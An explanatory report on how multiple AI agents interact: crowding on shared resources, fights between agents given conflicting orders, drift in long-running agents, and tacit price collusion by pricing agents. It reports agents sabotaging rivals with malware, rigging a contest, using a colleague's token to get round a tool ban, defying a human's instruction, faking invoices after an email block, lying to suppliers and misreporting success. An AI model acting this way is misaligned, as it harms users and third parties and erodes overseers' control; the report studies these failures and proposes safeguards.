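Models differ in how strongly they react. The warning about other drivers affected Claude and Gemini agents in the same direction as GPT agents, but added only 3 to 5 minutes to their trips instead of about 30. More capable models don't always get better results. Turning on reasoning in GPT-5.4 mini reduced the crowding, but agents using the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, crowded onto one road even without the warning.

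### Mixing models and adding random delays

Nobody has tested mixed groups on the two servers, but a rough estimate is possible from the published choices. Haiku agents always chose server A, and Gemini agents chose server B 68% of the time. If they kept those habits, a group of six Haiku and three Gemini agents would complete about 7.7 of the 8 possible jobs, more than either model achieved alone. The mixed group would do better because its combined choices happen to match the servers' sizes. If B were the larger server, adding Haiku agents would make the group perform worse.

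The same change can separate one model's agents and synchronize another's. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), agents read one another's positions and then moved around a circle. GPT agents synchronized when given numerical summaries but not histograms, and Claude agents did the reverse at the stronger of two settings.

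Random delays are simpler and suit brief surges. If 1,000 agents lose their connection and all retry after exactly 30 seconds, they collide again. If each waits a random time of up to a minute, about 17 retry each second.

The harness should choose the delay, because models are poor at acting randomly. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) put agents in groups of four and asked each to decide whether to take part in an activity, with a target of one third taking part. When all four received the same identification code, 91% of GPT-6 Sol groups were unanimous, compared with 19% expected by chance, because the agents based their decisions on the code. Telling them to choose randomly and independently reduced this only to 61%. When each agent instead received its own random number, all 768 answers from the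 three models tested were to take part exactly when the number was below one third.

But delays only spread demand over time. If a thousand shops want 10,000 covers and the wholesaler has 5,000, half the orders will still go unfilled.

### Rationing, prices and agreements

Rationing can remove the reason to flood a queue. If the system keeps one place in line for each agent and ignores repeated requests, an agent gains nothing by sending 1,800 a minute. Lee and colleagues suggest allocation caps and priority queues for agents that compete over scarce resources. But limits need to apply to owners rather than agents, because an owner can get around a per-agent limit by starting another hundred copies, just as the dishonest car seller opened new accounts.

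Rules for spreading demand work best when they cover every agent. In the server test, one rule sent agents with a random number below 0.22 to B and let the rest choose. Ezaki and colleagues found that this rule raised Haiku's completed jobs from 6.00 to 7.33 out of eight but lowered Luna's from 6.25 to 5.25, because many of the Luna agents free to choose also went to B. Assigning the other agents to A gave 7.46 with Haiku and Sol, but did not improve on the partial rule with Luna. A program that assigned the jobs directly could have completed all eight.

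A congestion price rises with demand. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Zhang and Chen, 2026) uses a version in which the price per unit is the total of all bids divided by the capacity. If shops bid £1,200 in total for 100 plant covers, each cover costs £12, and a shop that bid £60 gets five. If a frost warning makes every shop double its bid, the price doubles and each shop gets the same number of covers. Shops no longer gain by submitting the same bid many times, because each bid costs money, but the richest shops can outbid the rest. A discount announced in advance could also create a new rush, for example if a thousand similar agents all wait for the cheap rate at midnight.

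Agents could also agree on rules themselves. Anthropic suggests giving them a central forum, and notes that success depends on their instructions and on how readily the model cooperates. In its experiments, some agents defected together and others built the same kinds of program even though they could communicate, which suggests that a forum alone isn't enough. A limit that the queue's software enforces is more dependable than agents' promises not to flood the queue. Sellers' agents need extra care because they could also use a forum to agree on prices.

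## What do agents do when their instructions conflict?

Suppose the garden shop's sales manager tells one agent to list the steel spade at £33, and the finance manager tells another to list it at £39. Neither manager knows about the other's instruction. The first agent sets the price to £33, checks a minute later and finds £39. It sets £33 again, and the price changes back. Its record contains nothing about a second instruction, so the most likely explanation is a fault, such as an old script that resets the price. The agent finds the program responsible and switches it off. That program belongs to the second agent, which now finds its work blocked and looks for a workaround.

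Both agents are obeying orders, and neither has any reason to harm the shop, but their goals conflict because no price satisfies both managers. A lock on the price list wouldn't help, since the agents would take turns overwriting each other's prices.

A single agent can also receive conflicting instructions. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes a worker agent that edited a running job after a person had told it not to. The worker cited an instruction from its supervising agent as approval, although both agents had acknowledged the person's ban.

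### Three agents and one program

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment designed to give agents conflicting instructions. Each run used three copies of one Claude model, each on its own virtual machine. All three had to rewrite the same Python program, which ran on a fourth machine, but one had orders to use Go, another Rust and the third TypeScript. At the start, none knew that the others existed. Each run lasted four hours, and there were 120 runs per model.

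With every model, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to protect their own work and sabotage their rivals'. They disabled one another's accounts, repeatedly shut down one another's programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's. Anthropic describes some of the code they wrote as self-replicating malware.

Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, and by passivity if all but one refused to continue. It ended in a truce if all three agents agreed on a resolution, such as standing down. Anthropic classed the remaining runs as unsettled.

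| Model | How the runs ended | Time taken |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Mostly by force or unsettled | Dozens of runs never settled |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Mostly settled | Usually under two hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Mostly settled, in some runs by force and then a truce | Usually under two hours |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Truce in 98% of runs, in some cases after force | Usually under two hours |

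Agents that reached a truce typically did so by explaining their orders to one another, removing their hostile code and asking for a person to intervene. Some left written apologies, including an Opus 4.8 agent that wrote "I behaved badly" after hiding a program from its peers.

The 98% for Mythos 5 measures how reliably its agents end a fight, not how often they avoid one, because it includes runs in which one agent first locked out the others and later restored their access. Anthropic found that the Mythos models often did this, and warns that more capable models can use force sooner.

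A truce also leaves some users' work undone. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a tournament to see which language made the program run fastest. The Rust agent looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the other two agents gave up the tasks their users had assigned. That stopped the fighting, but the agents had made a decision that belonged to the users.

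Anthropic suspects that whether agents with conflicting instructions settle depends on whether they consider what the others are trying to do, and whether agents that can work unsupervised also have the judgement to stop and defer to a person. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to consider the other agents' aims.

### The fight over a shared directory

Anthropic says behaviour in real deployment inspired the experiment. It doesn't identify the case, but the system card for Mythos 5 describes a likely one. Anthropic had set Mythos 5 agents to work on mathematics problems, and its software sometimes started several of them in the same directory by accident. They shared files, tools and a limit on how many requests they could send. Many shut down the others' processes and tried to protect their own with disguised names, decoys and background programs that stopped duplicates.

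These agents had compatible instructions and could have solved every problem without preventing the solution of another, but sharing limited resources was enough to cause conflict. Some agents mistook interference from other agents for an automatic filter reacting to certain words in their reasoning. They changed their wording, which could not resolve the conflict.

The card calls such "multiagent turf wars" very rare and describes the one instance that Anthropic's monitoring found. It also reports that the monitoring found no "overtly malicious actions", so Anthropic evidently did not classify the fight that way. The card adds that Mythos 5 occasionally takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, somewhat more often than Opus 4.8 does.

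The card's executive summary calls the overall risk from misaligned models "low", but its detailed findings call it "very low", though higher than it was before Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic later chose "low" in its August 2026 Risk Report. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised its estimate because of recent cybersecurity incidents. Both ratings concern the chance of a catastrophe, not turf wars between agents.

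In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the August report concentrates on intentional harm and neglects the damage an AI might do while pursuing some other goal. Turf wars are a small example of such damage, since the agents were trying to finish their mathematics and other agents were obstructing them.

The count of "one instance" is also a minimum. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's first monitoring filter covers only part of the traffic, and the second discards many real problems, including most of those in two categories. Researchers then read about 50 records a week. A fight between agents may be especially hard to notice this way, because each agent's own record can look like an ordinary attempt to fix a broken program.

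### Why fighting back can seem sensible

A simplified version of the price dispute shows when an agent gains by using force. Suppose a promotion has 20 minutes left, and the first agent scores one point for every minute its own price is active. If it locks out whatever keeps resetting the price, it loses two points for the effort and risk. It loses no points for asking the managers, but they take 10 minutes to answer.

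If the agent believes a faulty script is resetting the price half the time, force gives it $20 - 2 = 18$ points. Asking gives it $5 + 10 = 15$ points, 5 while it waits and 10 after someone fixes the script. Force is the better choice here and also when the agent believes the obstacle is a saboteur that can't retaliate.

Now suppose the obstacle is another agent that breaks back in after a minute and locks out the first agent. Each then controls the price for half the time. The first agent earns 10 points for its half but loses 2 points each of the ten times it locks the other out, so it scores $10 - 10 \times 2 = -10$. If it pauses and asks instead, it earns nothing for 10 minutes and then has an even chance that the managers choose its price, for an average of 5 points.

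| What the agent believes | Points from force | Points from asking |
| :- | :- | :- |
| A script keeps resetting the price | 18 | 15 |
| Another agent will fight back every time | −10 | 5 |
| Another agent is there, but one lockout will end the matter | 18 | 5 |
| As above, and only the price the shop really wants earns points | 8 | 10 |

Retaliation can prevent conflict in a repeated game, but only if each side knows which of its actions the other is punishing. An agent that believes it is fixing a fault doesn't connect the next lockout with its own behaviour, so it concludes that the fault is worse than it thought and takes a stronger measure. The second agent does the same, and both escalate while believing they are only defending their work.

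Knowing that the other side is an agent may not stop this. Let $q$ be the chance that a single lockout is permanent. Force then has the higher average score if

$$18q - 10(1-q) > 5, \qquad q > \frac{15}{28} \approx 0.54$$

A more capable agent can expect a higher $q$, which may be why the Mythos models often locked out their rivals before negotiating.

The best reply changes more reliably when an agent recognises that the other's order may be as valid as its own. Its task is then to get the right price set without knowing which price that is. A permanent lockout has an even chance of enforcing the right price, so it earns $0.5 \times 20 - 2 = 8$ points on average. Asking earns nothing for the 10 minutes the managers take to reply, then one point a minute for the correct price, for a total of 10 points. If the managers take longer than 12 minutes, asking earns less than a lockout, so slow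 supervision can make a lockout look attractive even to a considerate agent.

### Were the settings too artificial?

Both cases involve conditions a careful operator would avoid. Anthropic itself calls the software in the mathematics incident a "slightly broken scaffold". In the experiment, it deliberately gave its three agents incompatible orders, and at least some of them had full administrative control of the disputed machine. The experiment therefore shows what these models do when their orders conflict and nobody has prepared them for it, but not how often agents fight.

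Broken set-ups do occur, though. Anthropic traced four security incidents to tests in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Reid and colleagues found that agents belonging to different employees also meet by accident. Two managers can also give contradictory orders without any technical fault.

The artificial setting may also have made the newest model look better than it is. Compared with many earlier Claude models, Mythos 5 more often considers whether it is being tested, and an agent that suspects a test may be quicker to apologise. Anthropic found that steering the model away from such suspicions didn't change its behaviour dramatically. Still, the system card mentions no truce among the Mythos 5 agents that fought over the directory. Some of them couldn't have negotiated one, because they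 mistook the other agents' actions for something like a word filter.

Each run also used three copies of the same model. Copies of Mythos 5 may agree easily because they reason alike, and we can't infer from the result what happens when one of them offers a truce to an agent that keeps fighting.

### Preventing and settling disputes

ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* (2026), a notice from Thailand's government cybersecurity team, attributes the attacks to conflicting instructions combined with weak controls. Anthropic's experiment compared different models but did not compare different controls, so the support for the remedies below comes from reasoning and from what happened in individual runs.

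The easiest fix is to tell each agent who else is present. The shop's harness could add a line such as "A second agent works on this price list for the finance manager", and a way to contact that agent. This corrects the mistaken belief that a faulty script is responsible, and in Anthropic's runs, agents ended the conflict when they recognised that the others had different orders. However, an agent may still use force if it expects to win.

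Ownership prevents the dispute from starting. If only one agent may change spade prices, the finance manager's order has to go to that agent, which has both instructions in its history and can point out the contradiction. With ownership, each mathematics agent would have had its own directory and a fixed share of the request limit.

Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. An agent rewriting a program needs permission to change and run it, but not to disable other users' accounts. Without permission to disable accounts, the agent is unlikely to lock anyone out permanently, which lowers $q$ in the calculation above. But the limits have to cover everything the agent can reach. In one of Anthropic's automated tests, Mythos 5 was barred from using a tool for submitting code. It found another employee's access token, called using it "ethically questionable"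 in its reasoning, and submitted the code under that person's name.

Some disputes will remain, and a named person with authority over both orders needs to settle them. If the sales and finance managers disagree about the spade's price, the shop's owner could decide. Until then, the harness should freeze the price at its last agreed value so that neither agent gains from the delay. Agents could still propose a compromise or run a tournament, but the owner would choose the criteria and confirm the result. The same rule would have kept the Go and TypeScript users from losing their projects to a contest they didn't know about.

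The problem is harder to solve by training agents to be more stubborn or more accommodating. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, warns that as training makes agents more eager to finish their tasks, smaller and smaller mistakes could set off conflicts, even between agents that are supposed to cooperate. Training them to resist exploitation by other agents could also make them hold more firmly to their current goal. But agents that readily give up their own task can be drawn into a group's misconduct. During a cyberattack by OpenAI agents on the company Hugging Face, one agent justified continuing by saying that its peers were doing it. The Go and TypeScript agents also gave way to their peers, but in their case this ended the fight.

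## What goes wrong when agents run for weeks or months?

Anthropic's fighting agents had four hours, and each new run began with no memory of the last. The garden shop's agents are supposed to work all year. Suppose a supplier tells the buyer in March that the shop can return unsold hedge trimmers until 30 September. By August the buyer has handled thousands of other messages, and the shop could miss its refund if that date has been lost or changed.

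### How details disappear and mistakes stay

When an agent's history grows too long for the model, the harness typically replaces the older part with a summary. Suppose it does this once a day, and each summary has a 98% chance of keeping the return date. After 150 days, the chance that the date is still there is

$$0.98^{150} \approx 0.05$$

Long-running agents therefore also keep notes in files. OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents, gives each agent a long-term memory file, a daily log and a tool for searching them. Before the harness shortens the history, it prompts the agent to save anything important. The agent's standing instructions are also in files it can edit.

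Notes prevent forgetting, but they also preserve mistakes. If the buyer writes down 30 November instead of 30 September, the wrong date will still be there after every summary. A bad decision can also become a standing rule, which is one way an agent's goals drift. *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), by the testing company Andon Labs, reports that Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments while running a simulated vending machine and wrote the practice into its notes as a policy.

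A larger context window may help less than expected. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested early-2025 models on an older version of the same task. Every model had runs that went off course because it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or fell into a loop from which it rarely recovered. These failures had no clear connection to when the context window filled up.

An agent can also get worse without anyone changing it. Levy and Berger (2026), in *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry*, list the things that change around it: the provider updates the model, a tool returns different fields, a permission expires, or a data source goes stale. If the shop's pricing agent loses access to a supplier's new price list, it may keep using the old one without any error message.

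### Six agents in a live laboratory

Long-lived agents can also pass bad habits to one another or keep one another busy. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues observed both in February (*Agents of Chaos*, 2026) when they ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks, each on its own virtual machine with persistent memory, email and command-line access. Four agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers talked to the agents by email and on Discord, a chat platform, and tried to make them fail.

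The longest failure began when a researcher told two agents, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The agents designed a coordination protocol that nobody had asked for, and Flux set up a scheduled job to check for Ash's messages indefinitely. At $50 per million tokens, the exchange would cost $3 in total. It used under 7,000 tokens a day, so it would probably not have triggered a daily spending limit.

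The researchers got the idea from a false alarm. Two agents seemed stuck in a loop, and their owner panicked and shut Flux down. In fact, a user had been prompting them every few messages.

In another test, Flux mistook its own Discord messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare the two. Ash correctly diagnosed the confusion but didn't step in, and Flux recognized its mistake after about six minutes. When a researcher asked Ash to monitor a file, it started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete.

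A false or hostile note can also reach other agents. One researcher persuaded Ash to co-write a "constitution" for the chat server and save a link to it in memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added "holidays" with special rules. When reminded of one of these holidays, Ash tried to get other agents to shut down and sent Flux a manipulative email. Ash also gave the link to a third agent, Jarvis, without being asked.

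The same openness could be useful. Doug, one of the Claude agents, had learned to download research papers and taught the other, Mira. The first instructions failed because Mira's machine had no browser and the website blocked it, but together they found an address that worked. Doug also warned Mira that a researcher was trying the same suspicious request on both of them, and Mira became more careful. But when someone emailed both agents, claiming to be their owner and to have been locked out by an impostor, they checked the story through the Discord account that the impostor had supposedly taken over. They rightly refused the request, but then took each other's agreement as further proof.

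None of this shows how often such failures happen. Shapira and colleagues wanted to establish that they can happen, and one example is enough for that. The researchers didn't record every failed attempt to break the agents, so a failure rate can't be calculated. The agents were also less independent than "two weeks" suggests, because people started most of their actions and scheduled tasks often failed to run.

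### A simulated year with one vending machine

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a standard test of whether newer models hold up better over time, which case studies can't measure. One agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and restocks the machine. It also pays a fee of $2 a day for the machine, and the run ends early if it can't pay for more than ten days in a row. Suppliers may cheat or go out of business, deliveries may be late, and customers may demand refunds.

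A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens of output. That would fill a 200,000-token context 300 to 500 times, so the agent depends on its notes and reminders. The score is the final bank balance, usually averaged over five runs.

Scores rose quickly in 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $8,018 and Opus 4.7 with $10,937. In early August, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported $11,182 for Opus 5, and GPT-6 Astra reached $15,515 in September. The best score in mid-November was $16,484, by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. Its lead over Astra is smaller than the $1,074 margin Andon Labs gives for Astra's score, so the order of the top two could be due to chance.

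Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000, according to a description of the test by Epoch AI, a research group. The best model earned about a quarter of that. The gap seems to come more from how well the models run the business than from a decline over time, since the top models used their tools at a steady rate all year and showed no sign of getting worse.

The score also rewards things other than coherence, including dishonesty. Claude Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous supplier had charged those lower amounts. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for. An equally coherent but honest agent might end the year with less money.

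Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models available, came only twelfth, with $9,628. It recognised the test and recalled details from the paper about it. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible set-up and a customer's complaint as a possible test question. 新智元 reports that it placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, paid 40% more than necessary for the same goods, and had trouble keeping track of things. Andon Labs thinks its caution only partly explains the result. Still, an agent that treats its customers as fictional may behave differently in a real shop, so its score is hard to interpret.

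Andon Labs also runs a version in which several agents compete at the same location, which raises the separate question of price-fixing.

### Twenty machines and a simple rule

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with ordinary software, since a rising score alone doesn't show which is better for a shop owner. Each agent ran 20 simulated vending machines from one warehouse for 180 days, starting with 40,000 yuan and a choice of 1,372 products. Orders took three days to arrive, stock could expire, and each visit to a machine cost 35 yuan. The researchers based demand on six months of sales from 99 real machines, but chose the price sensitivities and costs themselves.

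The competing program set its stock targets from the last 30 days of sales, refilled the machines weekly and tried out small price changes.

| Operator | Average final assets (yuan) |
| :- | :- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,350 |
| Fixed rules | 210,970 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,430 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 133,920 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,040 |
| Kimi K3 | 91,520 |

GPT-6.1 Sol beat the rules in all three of its runs, while the other four models didn't beat them in any of their twelve. Several of those four are cheaper models, and all the runs took place in one simulated world, so the ranking could change in a different one.

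The agents did not become more profitable with experience. In 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly in days 136–165 than in days 16–45. Holidays, weather and leftover stock also differed between the two periods, so Shi and colleagues don't conclude that the agents' decisions got worse. Some of the decisions do look like memory failures, though. On day 163, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of four machines when the warehouse had only three units. The system rejected all four transfers, and the agent then sent the three units to one machine. Five days later it tried the same four impossible transfers and made the same correction. In one Kimi K3 run, the agent bought an identical bundle of 21 products six times in five weeks. It ordered 80 more units of one of those products when the warehouse already had 2,158.

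The fixed rules can't make this kind of mistake, because they recalculate every order from current stock and recent sales instead of repeating an old plan. An agent could get the same protection by calling a program that applies these rules to routine orders, and using its own judgement only for unusual events, such as a supplier's bankruptcy.

### Three days with real money

In September 2026, Bottleneck Labs gave seven agents $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible. They ran for only 72 hours, but they dealt with real people and services. Together they earned nothing and spent nearly $3,200, most of it on running the models. Muse, Meta's model, put itself to sleep for over 40 hours in a row.

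The worst incident involved services that the agent shared with everyone else. According to Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), an agent on Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its email providers blocked it. It then used the payment company Stripe, which emails its invoices, to bill strangers for work it hadn't done. The fake invoices totaled $12,431, and Bottleneck Labs says it voided them all immediately. The email providers' block worked, but Stripe had no way of knowing about it. The agent treated the block as an obstacle to its goal, much as the agents in Anthropic's experiment had treated one another. Another agent, on Grok 4.5, collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from a discussion site and spammed them until one recipient complained publicly.

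In a similar test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models choose and run their own real businesses. In December 2026, it listed one that sold same-day funeral programmes, which had made two sales and lost $503, and another called Santa Picked Up, which had made four sales and lost $177. New businesses often lose money at first, but these results are a reason not to treat a simulated profit as a forecast of real profit.

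### Starting again from written notes

One remedy for a cluttered or misleading history is to end the session and start a new agent from a short written handover. Cursor restarted its coding agents periodically for this reason. The handover for the shop's buyer might contain the owner's current instructions, the open orders and the promises made to suppliers, each with a link to the original message.

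A restart removes clutter but not errors in the handover. The new agent can also repeat work the old one had already done. Wang and colleagues note that an agent restored from an earlier state may issue the same payment twice, because restoring its memory doesn't reverse what happened at the bank. Ordinary software often prevents this by sending the same key with every retry, so the bank can ignore the duplicate. But a model rewrites its request each time. If the harness calculates the key from the text, "50 hedge trimmers" and "fifty trimmers, 60 cm" will produce different keys, and the bank will accept both payments. The harness should instead give the purchase a number before the first attempt and store it outside the agent's history.

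The handover also needs regular checks against the real records: the bank statement, the suppliers' messages and the stock on the shelves. Suppose false notes enter the shop's files at a rate of $\lambda$ per day, and a check every $T$ days removes a share $c$ of those present. In the long run, the average number of false notes just before each check is

$$x = (1-c)\,x + \lambda T, \qquad x = \frac{\lambda T}{c}$$

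If agents add one false note every five days and a weekly check catches 80% of the false notes in the files, the number present just before each check levels off at $0.2 \times 7 / 0.8 = 1.75$. With no checks, the files would hold 73 false notes after a year. The calculation assumes that every false note is equally easy to catch, but a few that no record contradicts could stay permanently.

To help with those, the harness can store each note with its source and an expiry date, after which the agent must confirm the note or stop using it. A note about a delivery time might expire after a week, and one about a supplier's address after a year. For standing instructions, the agent should save the approved text rather than a link to a page that someone else can change. Saving the text would have protected Ash from the new holidays.

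### Health checks and a named owner

Permissions should expire too, so that a forgotten agent can't keep spending. But Levy and Berger list expired permissions as one cause of silent failure. The owner needs a warning before a permission expires, and an agent that loses a permission should stop with an error instead of continuing with old data.

Asking the agent whether everything is all right isn't much of a check. OpenClaw prompts its agents every 30 minutes to look for anything that needs attention, and hides the reply if there is nothing. In Shapira and colleagues' tests, agents sometimes reported success when the task hadn't succeeded. A better check tests the parts the agent depends on. Adapted from Levy and Berger's example, a daily check of the shop's pricing agent could require that:

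- the supplier's price list opens and is less than a week old;
- a test search for a steel spade finds the current page;
- the pricing tool responds with the expected fields;
- a sample answer contains a price, a tax rate and a source;
- a named person is still responsible for the agent and receives its alerts.

If a check fails, the harness can restrict the agent until someone fixes the problem. Levy and Berger's prototype classified six test cases correctly, but they had written the cases and the expected answers themselves. The prototype also runs on a language model, so it can degrade in the same ways as the agents it checks. An ordinary program could do at least the first three of the shop's checks.

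The last item on the list is easy to neglect. In the legal department of a large aerospace company, an agent built by an employee had begun handling sensitive work when someone asked who would be alerted if it stopped working correctly, and nobody could answer. The people who build such agents are often experts in law or purchasing rather than software, and they may change jobs while the agent keeps running.

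### Stopping when work is unfinished

Shutting down a group of agents is harder than switching off one chatbot, because each may be halfway through something that another relies on. If the owner kills the shop's buyer after it has paid for 50 trimmers but before it has updated the ledger, the next buyer will find no trimmers on order and may buy another 50. A safer shutdown would go in this order:

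1. The orchestrator stops assigning tasks, and the harness blocks new orders, payments and promises to customers.
2. Each worker finishes or reverses its current action. If it can do neither within a set time, it records exactly how far it got.
3. The harness cancels scheduled jobs and background scripts, including any that the agents created themselves.
4. A program compares the open tasks with the bank, the suppliers and the ledger, and a person settles the differences.
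5. The harness releases the locks, withdraws the agents' permissions and shuts them down.

In an emergency, such as an agent sending fake invoices, the owner should revoke the agent's permissions before dealing with its unfinished work. Whether or not it's an emergency, the harness has to enforce the stop, because an agent may not stop when it says it will. During an argument with a researcher, the agent Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, then answered the next person who wrote to it.

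## Can pricing agents reach cartel prices without talking?

The pricing agents in this section have different owners and opposed interests, and they can't exchange messages. Each can only set its own price and read its rival's.

Suppose the garden shop and one rival sell identical steel spades, which cost each shop £33 apiece including delivery and overheads. A hundred people a week want a spade and will pay up to £45. They buy from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices are equal. If both shops charge £45, they make a total profit of £1,200 a week, or £600 each. No other price would earn them more in total, so £45 is the monopoly price.

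If the shop drops its price to £44.99, it gets every buyer and makes £1,199. The rival can respond with £44.98, and the undercutting can continue until the price is close to £33. This is the competitive price, because neither shop gains by changing its price alone.

### When a cartel can last

A shop may leave the price at £45 if it expects to suffer later for a cut today. Suppose $n$ identical sellers share the monopoly profit $\Pi$ equally, and all the others sell at cost forever once one of them cheats. The cheat makes almost $\Pi$ once and nothing afterwards, while a loyal seller makes $\Pi/n$ in every period. Let the discount factor $\delta$ be today's value of £1 earned one period later. Loyalty is then at least as profitable as cheating if

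$$\frac{\Pi}{n}\left(1+\delta+\delta^2+\dots\right)=\frac{\Pi}{n(1-\delta)}\;\geq\;\Pi, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta\geq 1-\frac{1}{n}$$

Two sellers need a discount factor of at least 0.5 to sustain a cartel price. With eight sellers, the minimum rises to 0.875, because each could gain the other seven eighths of the market by undercutting the others.

Sellers are usually patient enough to sustain a cartel. A shop that reviews its prices weekly and could earn 5% a year on its money elsewhere has a discount factor of about 0.999, which would in theory support a cartel of hundreds. But the other members also have to notice when one cuts its price. If that takes them $k$ periods, the condition becomes $\delta^k \geq 1-1/n$.

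Most experiments use products that differ slightly, so that the dearer seller keeps some customers. In the usual test market, each unit costs 1.00 to supply, and the share of potential customers who buy from firm 1 is

$$q_1=\frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}+e^{(2-p_2)/0.25}+1}$$

where the final 1 stands for people who buy nothing. The competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.93. Working through the formula gives these profits per 100 potential customers:

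| Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's profit |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 22.3 |
| 1.93 | 1.93 | 33.7 |
| 1.66 | 1.93 | 41.2 |

The last row is the most that firm 1 can make by cheating for one period. With $\pi_D$ for the profit from cheating, $\pi_C$ for the cartel profit and $\pi_N$ for the competitive profit, the threat of permanent competition sustains the cartel if

$$\delta\geq\frac{\pi_D-\pi_C}{\pi_D-\pi_N}=\frac{41.2-33.7}{41.2-22.3}\approx 0.4$$

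The threshold is lower than for identical spades because a cheat wins fewer customers.

This theory shows that a cartel can last, but it also allows prices to stay competitive forever. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, note that it doesn't predict which outcome a particular pair of adaptive sellers will reach, so researchers have to run the agents to find out.

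### Algorithms that learned to punish

Software was setting prices long before language models. *Institutional AI* (2026) traces research on automated repricing back to the 1990s and cites a 2016 study that found repricing programs were widespread on Amazon's marketplace.

In 2020, the economists Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello put two learning programs in the test market above. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a table of how profitable each action has been in each situation. Each program chose among 15 prices based only on the last price each firm had set, so its table had $15\times15\times15=3{,}375$ entries. It usually chose the price with the best entry but sometimes tried a random one, less often as time went on. It updated the table after every period.

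A pricing agent and its rival settled well above the competitive price, although nobody had programmed the agent to cooperate and the two could communicate only through prices. When one cut its price, the other responded by cutting its own.

Many economists doubted that pricing programs would reach cartel prices without communicating in a real market, because the programs needed so long to learn. In a recent replication, each pair played 2.5 million periods, which would take over 6,800 years at one price a day.

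### GPT-4 sets the price

Language models don't need that long. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, used the same market but let two GPT-4 agents set the prices for 300 periods. In each period, an agent received its costs, the prices and its own sales and profits from the last 100 periods, and the plans and insights it had written the period before. Its top priority was to maximise long-run profit.

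The researchers tested two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. One repeated that the agent shouldn't do anything to undermine profitability. The other encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and pointed out that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both versions, but they were much higher with the first, and the two firms' joint profit came close to a monopolist's.

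Neither version mentions cooperation, so a shop owner could write the first one in good faith. Asking the model wouldn't reveal the problem either. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them into collusion, it answered no.

Fish and colleagues suspected that the agents were avoiding price wars. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers reset the simulation to earlier moments, replaced an agent's plan with a warning about price wars, and erased its insights. The agent's next price was higher by 0.039 on average. This effect is small compared with the monopoly price, which is 0.93 above cost, but it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

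Fish and colleagues also looked for retaliation in the price records. With the first version of the instructions, an agent's price was about 0.10 lower for every 1.00 drop in its rival's previous price. With the second version, it was 0.02 lower. They describe this as consistent with rewards and punishments.

### Forcing a price cut in a copy of the market

But prices can also move together without punishment, because a seller that thinks only about today's profit will lower its price somewhat when its rival does. To distinguish this response from punishment, *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) bases its audit on a price cut that neither agent chose to make.

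Researchers paused a running market and copied everything in it, including the agents' histories, their notes and the random numbers that would shape their future answers. In the copy, they forced one firm to cut its price for a single period. They then let both versions continue and compared the rival's prices.

Suppose both firms charge 1.81, and in the copy one is forced to cut its price to 1.63. If the rival charges 1.63 in the next period of the copy but 1.81 in the original, it has matched the whole cut, a response of 1 per unit. At these prices, a rival maximising only its current profit would respond by about 0.43 per unit, lowering its price to roughly 1.73, so only a larger response counts towards punishment.

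The profit formula shows why a full match is enough to deter the cut. At 1.81 each, both firms make 32.8 per 100 potential customers. The firm that cuts its price makes 36.7 for one period, a gain of 3.9. If it then returns to 1.81 while the rival charges 1.63, it makes only 23.0, which is 9.8 less than before the cut. If the rival had stayed at 1.81 throughout, the cheating firm would have kept its gain.

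Tran and Yu added three further checks:

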